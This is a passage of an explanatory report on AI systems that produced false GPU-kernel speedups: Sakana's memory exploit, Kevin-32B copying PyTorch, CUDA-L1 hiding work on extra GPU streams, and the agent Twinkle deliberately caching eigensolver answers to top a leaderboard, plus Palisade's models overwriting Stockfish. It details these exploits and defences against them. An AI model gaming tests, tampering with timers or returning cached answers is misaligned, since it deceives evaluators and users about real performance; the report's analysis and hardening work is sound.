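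These explanations of what happened are compatible. If the harness had been sound, there would have been no memory exploit for the search to find. Without the search, a faulty kernel would have been one bad result among many. Even with a bad harness and a long search, a careful rerun of the top kernels would have prevented the headline.

Explanations of the error conflict over who is to blame. Saying that "the system" found a way to cheat draws attention away from the people who wrote the check, though Sakana also apologised for its oversight. The benchmark's faults only partly excuse Sakana, because METR had used the same benchmark before Sakana's launch and thrown out a similar result.

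Before the launch, Sakana had also caught its system reusing PyTorch's output. This partly supports the company's account, since the search did tend to find exploits and Sakana had disclosed the problem. But it also means the company knew that another exploit was possible. That was the most likely explanation for any new speedup of 100x or more, and Sakana should have ruled it out before advertising the number.

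Removing a single exploit also helps less than one might expect. In the worked example, if a fix eliminates half of the false passes, lowering the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the share of tasks with a false winner falls only from 33% to 18%. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the researchers, who chose the benchmark, ran the search and knew that it had already exploited a flaw in their check once.

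### Cheating without intent

Sakana put "cheat" in quotation marks, while Halfacree used the word without them in the subtitle of his article, which says that the system "sometimes, cheats at its benchmarks". In everyday use, the word implies that someone knowingly breaks the rules.

Clark treats the Sakana case as another example of the behaviour seen in a chess experiment by Palisade Research, which studies AI risks. Palisade told language models to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and gave them access to the files that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes replaced Stockfish in the game's code or overwrote the position on the board, and DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly. These actions make sense only as ways to win without playing better chess.

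The 150x kernel can be explained as an accident, in which a model made a mistake, the check missed it, and the search kept the result because it was fast. Beyer called the code wrong in a subtle way, which is how one would describe an ordinary programming mistake. The prompts that Lange and colleagues describe contained earlier kernels, profiling data and general advice, which would have given a model little information about how the harness reused memory. A model could still have guessed this, and Sakana has not published any model's reasoning about this kernel.

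An ordinary checking error leads to reward hacking when the search starts selecting for it. Every test lets some wrong answers through, and a student whose wrong answer is marked correct by mistake has not hacked the exam. Similarly, a harness that passes one faulty kernel has simply made an error. But if the system then keeps that kernel because of its false score, prefers it to correct kernels and uses it as a model for new ones, the score is rewarding the fault. This can happen without any intent to cheat, as it did when the boat in CoastRunners came to circle for points.

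By this test, the 150x kernel counts as reward hacking by the system as a whole, whether or not any of the language models intended it. "Cheat" is acceptable shorthand, but it suggests a motive, and there is no evidence of one.

Intent still matters for predicting what will happen after a repair. Fixing the flaw stops an accidental exploit, at least until another is found by chance, but a model that reads the test harness for weaknesses can search for the next flaw directly.

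### Kevin-32B: copying the reference

Baronio and colleagues at Stanford and Cognition AI, a company that makes AI coding tools, trained Kevin-32B by reinforcement learning, so high-scoring answers changed the model's weights. Sakana's search changed only the collection of kernels. A bad habit can spread further in training, because the model can apply it to tasks where it hasn't used it before.

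Baronio and colleagues gave incorrect kernels a score of 0 and correct ones 0.3 plus their speedup, so a program that only called PyTorch scored about 1.3 without containing a new kernel. They often saw this in early experiments with smaller models, such as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Some programs copied the reference program. Others contained a broken CUDA kernel and fell back on PyTorch when it failed, or inherited the reference program's code under a new name.

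The training method strongly reinforced these copies even though their scores were modest. In one version, it generated 16 answers per task, subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score and divided by the standard deviation. If 15 answers fail and one copies PyTorch, the copy scores about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. A genuine kernel with a 100x speedup would get the same value if the other 15 answers failed, because the division removes the size of the score. If a model can't yet write a working kernel, the training reinforces only copying.

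Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, which could write some correct kernels. The switch did not stop the problem entirely. On Level 2 tasks, the model wrote new code for easy steps such as ReLU but left the convolution, the step most worth optimising, to PyTorch. The team then gave a score of zero to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

The Kevin-32B team caught these exploits during training, before publication. They reported a modest mean speedup of 1.10x, up from 0.53x for QwQ-32B, using the best of 16 runs per task. Copying PyTorch gives a speedup of about 1x, so it could have inflated the success rate but could not have produced a large headline speedup. The copying also stopped the smaller models from learning to write kernels, which gave the team a strong reason to investigate.

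### CUDA-L1: from 17.7x to 3.12x

CUDA-L1 is another model trained by reinforcement learning, from a team called DeepReinforce. Its timing error did produce a spectacular headline. The first version of the paper appeared in July 2025, five months after Sakana's launch, and its results on the 250 KernelBench tasks differ greatly from those in the current version:

| Speedup over PyTorch | First version | Current version |
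|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.7x | 3.12x |
| Median | 1.81x | 1.42x |
| Maximum | 449x | 120x |

The mean fell by 82% and the median by 22%, much as expected from the worked example. The main reason was a flaw in KernelBench's timing. The harness put a start marker and an end marker on the GPU's main stream, or queue of work, and measured the time between them. CUDA-L1's programs created extra streams and put the work there. The main stream then had nothing to wait for, so the GPU reached the end marker almost immediately. The harness waited for the remaining work only after it had stopped the clock, so the answer could still be correct.

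The current version of *CUDA-L1* reports that 82 of the 250 programs (33%) used this loophole, producing an overall mean speedup of 18x. If the other 168 programs averaged 3.12x, the 82 would have needed to average about 48x to produce that mean. The fix makes the main stream wait for all the other streams before the end marker.

The current version of *CUDA-L1* lists the loophole among the exploits found during the "initial training procedure". But the first version listed only two kinds of reward hacking, neither of them this one, and reported the inflated mean as its main result. After publication, a user wrote on the paper's Hugging Face page that a group of people had independently tested the programs and found severe benchmarking errors, including the missing synchronisation between streams. The authors replied that they had fixed it. The abstract on that page still gives 17.7x.

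The loophole was public knowledge by then, since METR had excluded solutions that used streams from its February results.

Users on GitHub found another trick, called lazy evaluation, in which a program returns a placeholder instead of an answer. The placeholder does the calculation only when the harness compares it with the reference, after the timer has stopped. *CUDA-L1* credits these users with the discovery and describes two further exploits from training. Some programs reduced the size of the task, for example by processing a smaller batch of inputs. Others stored each answer under the memory address of its input and returned it whenever that address came up again. The stored answers were usually wrong, but the check's tolerance let a few pass.

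The Hugging Face user tested five randomly chosen tasks and found speedups below 1.5x after fixing the timing and removing features that PyTorch already offers. One of these is CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernel launches and replay it with little overhead. PyTorch users can turn this on too, so a fair test would use it on both sides or neither. In response, Sakana AI added comparisons with torch.compile and with CUDA graphs. The median speedup over PyTorch with CUDA graphs is 1.20x. Five tasks are too few to establish a typical speedup, but both results suggest that the speedups are modest.

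It is also doubtful how much of CUDA-L1's gain comes from writing kernels. *CudaForge* criticises it for often returning PyTorch's official implementations. In the CUDA-L1 paper's example of a 64x speedup, on the diagonal-matrix task, the optimised program is a single line of PyTorch.

Even the surviving maximum speedup of 120x comes from a task whose answer is always the same. The reference program on the *CUDA-L1* project page performs a 3D convolution and a normalisation, replaces every positive number with zero, and then replaces every negative number with zero, so the output is all zeros. CUDA-L1's program prepares an array of zeros in advance and returns it. As with Sakana's constant-output kernel, the answer is correct but the speedup has nothing to do with convolutions. *CUDA-L1* nevertheless calls this its most impressive speedup and presents it as evidence that the model discovers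 "fundamental mathematical and computational insights". It corrected its timing but still advertised the largest speedup without considering whether the task was a meaningful test.

### The eigensolver that topped the GPU MODE leaderboard

GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, runs public competitions for fast kernels. In one 2026 competition, entrants had to compute eigendecompositions of symmetric matrices, which means finding the directions that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the factor for each direction. An entry under the name msuiche took first place with an average time of 1.203 ms. The next entry took 7.100 ms, almost six times as long.

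The entry was the work of an AI agent called Twinkle, and the only detailed account is a post written by the agent itself, Twinkle, in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*. The harness first ran each program on copies of the test matrices, without a timer, to check its answers. It then timed the program on matrices with the same contents, in the same process. The entry exploited this in four steps:

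1. During the untimed check, it computed the correct answer with a real solver.
2. It stored the answer under a fingerprint made from the input's dimensions and 256 of its numbers.
3. During the timed run, it calculated the fingerprint again.
4. It found the stored answer and returned it.

The 1.203 ms was therefore mostly the time taken to make the fingerprint and look it up. The harness cleared one of the GPU's hardware caches before each run, but this did not affect the answers the program had saved. Twinkle's best program without the trick took 29.9 ms, about 25 times as long, and would not have reached the top twenty.

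Unlike Sakana's memory exploit, this one returned the right answer on every test, but it would not always do so on other inputs. The program sampled only 256 numbers from an input, and the largest inputs contained about 168 million. Two different inputs could easily agree on those 256 numbers, and the program would then return the answer for the wrong input.

The exploit was also deliberate. Twinkle describes reading the evaluation code closely and finding that the quickest route to a better score "ran through its timer boundary". According to the post, whether this was cheating depends on the contract. A service whose customers often send the same matrix should store its answers, and 1.203 ms would be an accurate figure for a repeated request. But the competition was meant to measure new calculations, and the post says the other serious entries did theirs during the timed period. This distinction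 is sound, and it makes the 1.203 ms entry a reward hack in this competition, even though the same code could be useful elsewhere.

The result was already public when the agent's owner saw it at the top of the ranking and asked how the program could be so fast. By 13 July 2026, the cached entry had disappeared from the leaderboard. The leader's time was then 6.598 ms, and the owner's remaining entry was 27th, at 39.976 ms.

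## What Sakana withdrew, what it revised and what held up

Sakana admitted the day after the launch that its system had cheated, but did not withdraw any particular number. Based on later figures, typical gains seem to have been well below 2x. Sakana never published the old and new results side by side, so readers have to compare several documents to work out what was corrected.

### The statement of 21 February

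Sakana posted its statement on X, and Scrapbox preserves the text. The company made five points:

1. The system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". Sakana did not count the cases or list the kernels.
2. The system could also find "other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks". Sakana gave no examples, but the constant-output convolution fits this description.
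3. Sakana had strengthened its correctness check and its timing code "to eliminate many of such loopholes".
4. It apologised to readers for its oversight.
5. It promised to revise both the paper and the results "soon", and to discuss how reward hacking had affected them and how to reduce it.

The third point covers "many" loopholes rather than all of them, and Halfacree, in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, took the statement to mean that the system might still cheat. The mention of timing code suggests a second fault besides the memory exploit.

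The edited February paper omits both details. Lange and colleagues write there that they made the harness more robust "to eliminate such loopholes", but they leave out the word "many" and do not mention the timing code or the other exploits. The post on X was more accurate. When Sakana later ran a redesigned system on KernelBench, the system again exploited badly chosen tasks.

### From 100x to between 1.1x and 2x

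David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, gave Nikkei Asia a new estimate of the gain. He said preliminary results showed it would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of the interview by the news aggregator Techmeme.

A kernel that is 10% faster has a speedup of 1.1x, and one that is 100% faster has a speedup of 2x. (The percentages must refer to speed, since cutting running time by 100% would leave none.) If an operation takes PyTorch 3 ms, the new time would be between 2.73 and 1.5 ms under Ha's range, and between 0.3 and 0.03 ms under the launch claim of 10–100x. Although both ranges use the same digits, a 100x speedup is a gain of 9,900%.

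Ha abandoned the headline claim in his estimate, but Sakana's medians of 1.34x and 1.52x both fall within his range. The range is too wide to confirm either median, and it is unclear from the summary whether he meant typical kernels or the best ones. The summary also repeats the mistaken idea that the original claim was about training.

### The redesigned system

Lange and colleagues published a new paper in September 2025, seven months after Sakana said a revision would come soon. The same six authors dropped the name "AI CUDA Engineer" from the title and tested a redesigned system on robust-kbench, their own benchmark, which has stricter checks.

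The system still translates PyTorch code into a working kernel, then searches for faster versions over ten rounds. The main addition is a screening step. In each round, language models write eight candidates instead of four, and three model-based verifiers judge whether each candidate will compile, use memory correctly and give the right numbers. The four with the most votes go to the GPU for testing. Newer models write the code: o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in some experiments.

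Screening saves GPU time but cannot replace testing the kernels. Lange and colleagues tuned each verifier on 30 kernels, a balanced mix of correct and faulty ones, so guessing would be right about half the time. The verifiers were right 82% of the time about compilation, 80% about memory and 73% about numerical errors. The numerical verifier was the least reliable, although it matters most for catching kernels that return wrong answers. In forward passes, screening raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%, mainly by removing code that would not compile.

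### What the new kernels achieved

Lange and colleagues summarise their results as speedups of up to 2.5x in forward passes and smaller gains in backward passes. They tested twelve kernels. The forward kernels for LayerNorm and cross-entropy each lost to the faster PyTorch baseline, as described earlier. These are the other ten on an H100:

| Operation | Pass | Over PyTorch eager | Over torch.compile |
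|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, a rescaling step in the Llama language model | Forward | 3.93x | 2.39x |
| Llama feed-forward block | Forward | 1.00x | 1.02x |
| ResNet block, part of an image classifier | Forward | 2.49x | 2.59x |
| MNIST convolution, ReLU and pooling | Forward | 3.40x | 5.49x |
| MNIST linear layer | Forward | 2.21x | 6.16x |
| MNIST linear layer and ReLU | Forward | 2.65x | 5.58x |
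| MNIST linear layer | Backward | 1.19x | 1.84x |
| MNIST linear layer and ReLU | Backward | 1.20x | 1.87x |
| MNIST max pooling | Backward | 1.14x | 1.09x |
| MNIST cross-entropy | Backward | 0.97x | 1.98x |

Several of these speedups exceed 2.5x, so this time the headline figure was lower than the best results in the paper. Eight of the twelve kernels beat the faster of their two baselines, one ties and three are slower. The median speedup is about 1.2x.

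Eight of the twelve kernels belong to a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and some of their operations are tiny. In the printed settings for the backward pass of the linear layer, the layer turns 128 numbers into 10 for each of 64 images. The backward pass takes about 330,000 arithmetic operations, which an H100 at peak speed could finish in about five billionths of a second. Launching a kernel takes far longer, so the 1.19x speedup comes more from lower overhead than from faster arithmetic. It is useful to someone training a network of this size, but it is weak evidence about large models.

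The Llama and ResNet results are more informative. The system gained nothing on the feed-forward block, which is mostly large matrix multiplications, where Nvidia's libraries are hardest to beat. RMSNorm does little arithmetic and moves a lot of data, so fusion can help more, and a 2.39x speedup over torch.compile is a good result for that operation.

Gains in backward passes were smaller, at most 1.20x over PyTorch's eager mode. Lange and colleagues suggest that models are trained on less backward code, and that backward kernels are more complex because they may have to recompute intermediate values. Sakana's system still beat PyTorch on three of the four backward tasks, while Kevin-32B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat PyTorch on none, even with the best of 40 attempts taken from each.

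The search helped less consistently in forward passes. On LayerNorm, Claude's best of 40 attempts reached a 10.91x speedup over eager, close to the system's 12.52x. On the linear layer, Claude reached 2.1x and the system 2.21x. Claude did better on cross-entropy, with 1.83x against the system's 0.91x. But it reached only 0.39x on the linear layer with ReLU, against the system's 2.65x, and produced no working kernel for the ResNet block.

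### New input shapes and other GPUs

The search had timed each kernel on inputs of a single shape. When Lange and colleagues tried other shapes, the kernels for LayerNorm and for the linear layer with ReLU lost much of their speed advantage, while the ResNet kernel kept its advantage. A kernel can lose speed this way and still give correct answers, for example because a thread arrangement that keeps the whole GPU busy on one matrix may leave much of it idle on a smaller one.

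This matters less to a company that runs one model with fixed shapes than to a library that has to work for every user. A language model's input shapes can change from one request to the next, for example from a short question to a long document. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that achieving gains across many shapes "remains a challenge".

The speedups also depend on the GPU. The ResNet kernel's speedup over eager fell from 2.49x on the H100 to 1.34x on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and 1.40x on an A6000, a workstation card. For the backward pass of max pooling, a 1.14x speedup on the H100 became a slowdown on the other two cards, at 0.92x and 0.77x. A user with different hardware would need to time the kernels again and perhaps repeat the search.

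### Old and new claims

| | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 250 KernelBench tasks | 12 kernels on robust-kbench |
| Models that optimise kernels | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o | o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 |
| Headline speedup | 10–100x | Up to 2.5x in forward passes |
| Speedup on KernelBench | Median of 1.34x over all tasks | Average of 1.49x on Levels 1 and 2 after filtering |
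| Backward passes | Not tested | Up to 1.20x over eager |
| Speed on new input shapes | Not tested | Kept on one operation, reduced on two |
| Level 1 and 2 tasks translated | 94.5% | 95% |
| Model fees per kernel | $15 | $5 |

The translation claim held up best. In February, at least one model translated 189 of the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. The redesigned system translated 95% of the same tasks under a much stricter tolerance than KernelBench's. Because it used a newer model, its result does not prove that every February translation was sound, but language models clearly could turn most of these PyTorch programs into working code.

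The low cost also held up. Optimizing an operation cost $5 in fees and took under two hours on four GPUs, so a lasting 1.2x speedup would soon pay for itself if the operation were heavily used.

The speedups are harder to compare, because Sakana changed the tasks, the models and the check all at once.

### How easy the correction is to trace

Sakana responded quickly, named the outsider who had helped and apologised unreservedly. But someone who looks up the original claims today may not learn about the problem.

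The web address of the launch post now shows the abstract of the later paper by Lange and colleagues, with no note from Sakana about what the page used to claim. A reader who follows a link from a February 2025 article therefore finds neither the 10–100x claim nor its correction.

The February paper contains an admission, but Sakana put it on page 22, in a list of technical challenges. The edited paper still has its original date of 20 February 2025, and its abstract still includes the claim of speedups of at least 50x.

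In November 2025, nine months after the statement, Lange and colleagues still advertised the 381x and 147x speedups on the paper's companion web page, with no correction.

The main text of the September paper also doesn't mention the February correction. Lange and colleagues cite their earlier paper as a source on how language models cheat, for instance by removing redundant operations or hard-coding answers, but they don't say that Sakana itself had published false speedups caused by a memory exploit in its own harness. They describe speedups of 50–120x on KernelBench as "fake", and their two examples are the same kinds of operation that the February abstract advertises. In effect, they retracted that claim, but only readers who compare the two papers would notice.

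Sakana had also promised revised results, but there is little sign that it recalculated the old ones. The edited paper gives the same medians and count of successful tasks as the uncorrected web page. These numbers may be roughly right, but a reader can't tell whether Sakana reran the kernels and got the same results or just kept the old numbers.

A short, dated note on the launch page, listing the affected kernels and linking to the new paper, would have solved most of this. The CUDA-L1 team eventually reported how many of its programs had used the timing loophole, but Sakana has published no such count.

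### Nvidia's audit of the archive

Researchers at Nvidia provided an outside estimate of what held up. In March 2026 they filtered Sakana's kernel archive to compare it fairly with their own system, described in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*. They looked for the fastest acceptable kernel for each of 59 KernelBench tasks that matter for modern language models. A language model reviewed the candidates in order of speed and rejected those that gamed the benchmark or only called PyTorch.

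| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Accepted with no issue | 28 |
| Accepted with a minor issue | 24 |
| Rejected because the code only called PyTorch | 3 |
| Rejected for gaming the benchmark | 2 |
| No correct kernel in the archive | 2 |

The 52 accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13x over PyTorch, which cuts running time by about 12%. If the other seven tasks count as 1x, since a user could keep PyTorch for those, the mean falls to about 1.11x.

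The researchers use the label "minor issue" for kernels that do the intended work but contain a small flaw, which could still cause trouble in practice. Some kernels, for example, store a copy of a network's weights and would keep using it after the weights changed. Others assume that an array occupies one unbroken stretch of memory, which is true in the benchmark but not in every program. Almost half of the accepted kernels had some flaw of this general kind, so an engineer would need to review them before use.

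The reviewer went through 450 candidates to find the 52, but this does not mean that nearly 90% of Sakana's kernels were bad, because some 350 of the 398 rejections could have come from the five rejected tasks. For those tasks, it had to check every correct kernel in the archive, with an average of about 70 per task. On the other tasks, it would then have rejected only about one kernel for each one it accepted.

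The gap between 1.34x and 1.13x does not measure the effect of cheating, because the first figure is a median over 250 tasks and the second is a geometric mean over 52. The Nvidia selection also leans towards single operations, with 32 of its 59 tasks from Level 1, where Sakana's own median was only 1.13x. The researchers had already excluded two tasks with known shortcuts, so their count of two gamed tasks understates the problem in KernelBench as a whole.

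The audit's main weakness is that nobody reran the kernels, so its speedup figures come from Sakana's own measurements. Ha's range and the September results also rely on Sakana's measurements. All three sources report modest gains, but they do not independently confirm any exact figure.

The researchers also had a stake in the comparison, since their own system achieved larger speedups, from 1.56x to 2.79x depending on the model. They were fairly generous to Sakana, because they accepted flawed kernels and kept looking after each rejection. However, they attribute the whole archive to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the February paper describes several models from three companies.

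The archive may also have changed before the researchers accessed it on 10 March 2026, more than a year after the launch. Anyone who wants to apply the 1.13x figure to the original release would first need to check the dataset's change history on Hugging Face to see whether Sakana removed or replaced any kernels.

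## Building a check that is harder to cheat

No single test catches every false speedup, so evaluators now combine several. They vary the inputs, hide some tests, use a faster baseline, protect the timer, compare running times with the hardware limit, and have language models read the code. On one Nvidia benchmark in 2026, such checks rejected 14.5% of submissions. The kernels that pass show that some speedups are real, though average gains are usually below 3x.

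### Varied inputs, shapes and initial weights

A kernel can pass by relying on something that happens to be true of the test data, so an evaluator should start by changing the data. Lange and colleagues did this in robust-kbench, where a task comes with several input configurations and several sets of initial weights. Each kind of variation catches a different fault:

- New values catch a kernel that returns a stored answer or assumes that every input is positive.
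- New shapes catch a kernel that works at only one size, such as the diagonal-matrix kernel that could give wrong answers with 4,100 columns.
- New initial weights catch a kernel that depends on a network's starting state. Layer normalisation, for example, normally starts with every scale at 1 and every shift at 0. A kernel that ignored both would match PyTorch until someone trained the network.

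In KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab added an option to draw inputs from several random distributions. Some include negative numbers, some produce more extreme values, and some are always positive. Any distribution with negative numbers would have exposed GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, which needed positive inputs. The option is off by default.

Researchers disagree about whether to vary the shapes. Zhang and colleagues keep them fixed because they accept kernels written for one size. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop for exactly 64 channels. Knowing the number in advance lets the compiler write out all 64 steps and keep intermediate values in the GPU's fastest memory, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

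They also point out that testing new shapes would not have caught the ReLU kernel, because it switched to correct code at all other sizes. Shape tests are therefore not enough on their own, but anyone who claims that a kernel works in general still needs them.

### Hidden tests

KernelBench shows the model the code that generates the test inputs, so a model can tailor its kernel to them. Zhang and colleagues added tests that the model doesn't see. They run each kernel on four versions of the inputs and count it as wrong if it fails on any of them:

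| Inputs | Faults they can expose |
|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow and rounding errors with larger numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Errors close to zero |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that need positive inputs |

On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. Most of these tasks (26) were single operations from Level 1. The negated inputs caught the most failures.

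Some of the failures were accidental bugs. GPT-5.5 wrote a normalisation kernel that computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is mathematically correct, but when the two numbers are nearly equal, the rounding errors can be larger than their difference. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, 0.236 on the tripled ones and 0.089 on the smallest ones. A user would want to know about such a bug even though the model was not cheating.

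Testing kernels on hidden inputs can't expose a badly chosen task. On three tasks the correct answer is always zero, and GPT-5.5's kernels got apparent speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x by returning zeros. One of these tasks has the same steps as the convolution behind CUDA-L1's 120x claim. Zhang and colleagues found the three tasks by running the PyTorch reference with three random seeds on each version of the inputs and looking for outputs that never changed, then removed them. An evaluator can run this test before asking a model for any kernels.

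Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark for Nvidia's B200 GPU with 235 tasks drawn from 124 AI models. They ran an optimising agent on every candidate task and dropped those where it could gain speed by exploiting an ambiguity in the specification.

Hidden tests also lose their value if the search can learn from them. An agent that sees which hidden test it failed can adjust the kernel until it passes without fixing the underlying fault. A system like Sakana's should keep such tests out of its feedback and run them only at the end. The four versions are also public now, so a future model could anticipate them. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel, guess which assumptions are built into it and write tests that break them.

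### A faster baseline

A correct kernel can still show an inflated speedup if the baseline is slow. Since 2020, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a mode called TF32, which shortens 32-bit numbers to 19 bits and multiplies matrices on specialised units called tensor cores. PyTorch users can turn it on with one setting, with little loss of accuracy for most neural networks. Standard KernelBench leaves it off, so a model can get a large speedup just by using the tensor cores.

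Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 for the baseline. On Level 2, this lowered GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and adding the hidden tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85x. On Level 1, the hidden tests alone lowered it from 1.37x to 1.17x, and turning on TF32 for the baseline then lowered it to 0.90x. Over all three levels, the best model's kernels were slower than PyTorch.

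This result may be too pessimistic. The researchers left the models' kernels unchanged and replaced the baseline time with a faster one. They acknowledge that this penalises a model for leaving matrix multiplication to Nvidia's library, which is often the best choice. In one example, GPT-5.5 combined the four steps after a multiplication into one kernel, and the program ran at 0.21x the baseline speed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fusion saved little time, but a small saving should not make the program almost five times slower. More likely, the multiplication in GPT-5.5's program ran without TF32 while PyTorch's ran with it. A user could turn on TF32 for both.

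Their tests in BF16 avoid this problem because PyTorch uses the tensor cores for BF16 by default. In these tests, GPT-5.5 reached 0.90x on Level 1, 1.63x on Level 2 and 1.12x on Level 3. Fusion helps more in BF16 because the multiplication takes less time, so moving data takes a larger share of the total. But these figures are relative to PyTorch eager, and torch.compile would be a harder baseline on Levels 2 and 3.

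A faster kernel can also use more memory. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% had higher peak GPU memory use than PyTorch. The speedup is no use if the extra memory means the model no longer fits on the GPU.

### Protecting the timer

CUDA-L1's programs and the GPU MODE eigensolver could both return correct answers while their measured times were false. Better correctness tests would not have helped, so the harness has to protect the timer too. Lin and colleagues use a different defence for each type of exploit:

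| Type of exploit | Main defence |
|---|---|
| Work hidden from the timer | A ban on extra GPU streams, and a count of running threads |
| Tampering with the timer | A check that the timing functions are unchanged |
| Reuse of saved answers | Copied inputs at a new memory address for every run |
| A placeholder instead of an answer | A requirement that the output be an ordinary, finished array |
| Correct work only on the first run | Several correctness tests with random inputs |

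The harness also reduces ordinary timing errors. It fixes the GPU's clock speed, clears one of its caches before every timed run and averages three trials of 50 runs each. Each submission runs in its own process, so a faulty one can't affect the next.

Copying the inputs would not have stopped the GPU MODE eigensolver, because it recognised matrices by their contents, which copying does not change. Lin and colleagues use a language model to spot this kind of reuse in the code. Timing each run on new numbers would be a more direct defence, though generating them takes time.

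Some submissions also contained precompiled machine code, which someone reviewing the source code can't read. If the harness accepts such files, code review loses much of its benefit.

### Hardware-limit alarms

A harness can calculate the hardware limit for each task and flag any kernel that beats it. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, the Nvidia researchers flagged kernels that were more than 10% faster than the limit. The tasks use 32-bit numbers, but the researchers calculated the limit for 16-bit arithmetic to avoid wrongly flagging kernels that computed at lower precision, which they allowed.

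The physical-limit check rarely flagged a kernel. On the 59 tasks tested, the limit allowed a geometric mean speedup of 7.46x over PyTorch, so a kernel could skip much of its work and still appear physically possible. A check like this would catch Sakana's 150x kernel but would often miss a false speedup of 3x.

Lin and colleagues also build the hardware limit into the score. They measure how far the baseline's time and the kernel's time are from that limit, then divide the baseline's gap by the sum of the two gaps. If the limit is 1 ms, the baseline takes 3 ms and the kernel takes 1.5 ms, the gaps are 2 ms and 0.5 ms, so the score is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 0.8. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1.

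No valid result can exceed 1 on this score, so a few enormous results can't dominate the mean as they can with an average speedup. A kernel that beats the limit triggers a review of both the kernel and the limit, since either could be wrong. The tool that calculates the limits uses only array sizes, so it can miss a legitimate shortcut that depends on the arrays' values.

### Code review by language models

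Language models can review far more kernels than people can, but a model built to find mistakes may miss cheating. Sakana's three verifiers, which were right 73% to 82% of the time, check for errors in compilation, memory use and numerical output, not for deliberate shortcuts. The constant-output convolution has none of these errors, so even perfect versions of the verifiers would pass it.

The accuracies are uncertain because Lange and colleagues tested the tuned prompts on only about 20 new kernels, so a single mistake changes the accuracy by about five percentage points.

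The Nvidia researchers used a language model to look specifically for gaming, their term for getting a fast time without doing the intended work. The model was given the reference program, the kernel, its speed and a description of the work the task should require. It found hard-coded answers, skipped steps, partial computations and formulas fitted to the test inputs. A separate program identified kernels that only called existing library functions.

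Zhang and colleagues tested how well such reviewers agree. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and beaten the TF32 baseline:

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Neither model found a hack | 405 |
| Only GPT-5.5 found a hack | 34 |
| Only Claude found a hack | 8 |
| Both found a hack | 6 |

The researchers then reviewed the six kernels on which both models agreed. They confirmed four as hacks, or 0.9% of the total, and judged the other two to be legitimate code for a fixed size. (Their appendix still labels all six as "residual hacks".)

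Even the four are not equally convincing. One applied a set of labels to the rows of a table instead of its columns, which could easily be an ordinary bug. It passed because the test averaged about a billion random values. Another multiplied a sequence of numbers and stopped once the product reached zero. This is correct for finite inputs because every later product is also zero, but the 4.3x speedup depended on test values whose product reached zero early.

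However, four probably undercounts the wrong kernels. The eight that only Claude flagged contained incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the test's tolerance. Adding them gives 12 doubtful kernels, or 2.6%. Requiring two reviewers to agree reduces false alarms, but here it also excluded real errors.

Zhang and colleagues had the models rewrite the four confirmed hacks without seeing the test inputs or exact sizes, and the shortcuts disappeared. This defence is promising, but it was tested on only four tasks, and someone has to write a suitable description of each task by hand.

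### How much cheating remains

Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of about 4,060 submissions from their optimising agents:

| Type of exploit | Rejected | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Tampering with the timer | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work hidden on other GPU streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reuse of saved answers | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |
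| Total | 589 | 14.5% |

The largest category, lower precision, is also the most debatable. Lowering precision is a normal optimisation when the answer stays accurate enough, and the harness sometimes permits it, whereas tampering with the timer is not a legitimate optimisation. Without the lower-precision category, the rate is 8.1%.

In the other Nvidia study, filtering sharply lowered the reported speedup. Its researchers gave models μCUTLASS, a compact language for describing a kernel's main design choices, which a compiler then turns into code. With GPT-5.2, the geometric mean speedup was 5.34x without filtering and 2.85x with it. The filters excluded 306 of at most 2,360 attempts, or at least 13%. Such a small share could nearly double the average because the search kept the fastest result for each task.

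Some of the inflated speedup was real. For GPT-5-mini with μCUTLASS, the speedup rises from 1.27x to 2.28x if kernels that only call PyTorch's own functions are allowed. These kernels give valid answers, and a user would welcome the extra speed, but the researchers excluded them because they wanted to measure kernel writing.

They also concluded that stronger models cheat more, but one of their comparisons is unfair. They compared 306 exclusions for GPT-5.2 with 113 for GPT-5-mini, although only GPT-5.2 was using μCUTLASS. The counts by type of exploit are better evidence. GPT-5.2 produced 104 to 139 hard-coded answers per version of the agent, while GPT-5-mini with μCUTLASS had 50 cases of gaming of any kind.

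Many of these cases were copies, because once an agent had found a shortcut, its later attempts tended to reuse it, and the agent did not return to legitimate methods. The number of flagged attempts therefore overstates how often a model found a new exploit. The copying also suggests that a search should remove suspicious kernels as it goes, whereas the Nvidia team ran its review only after the search had finished.

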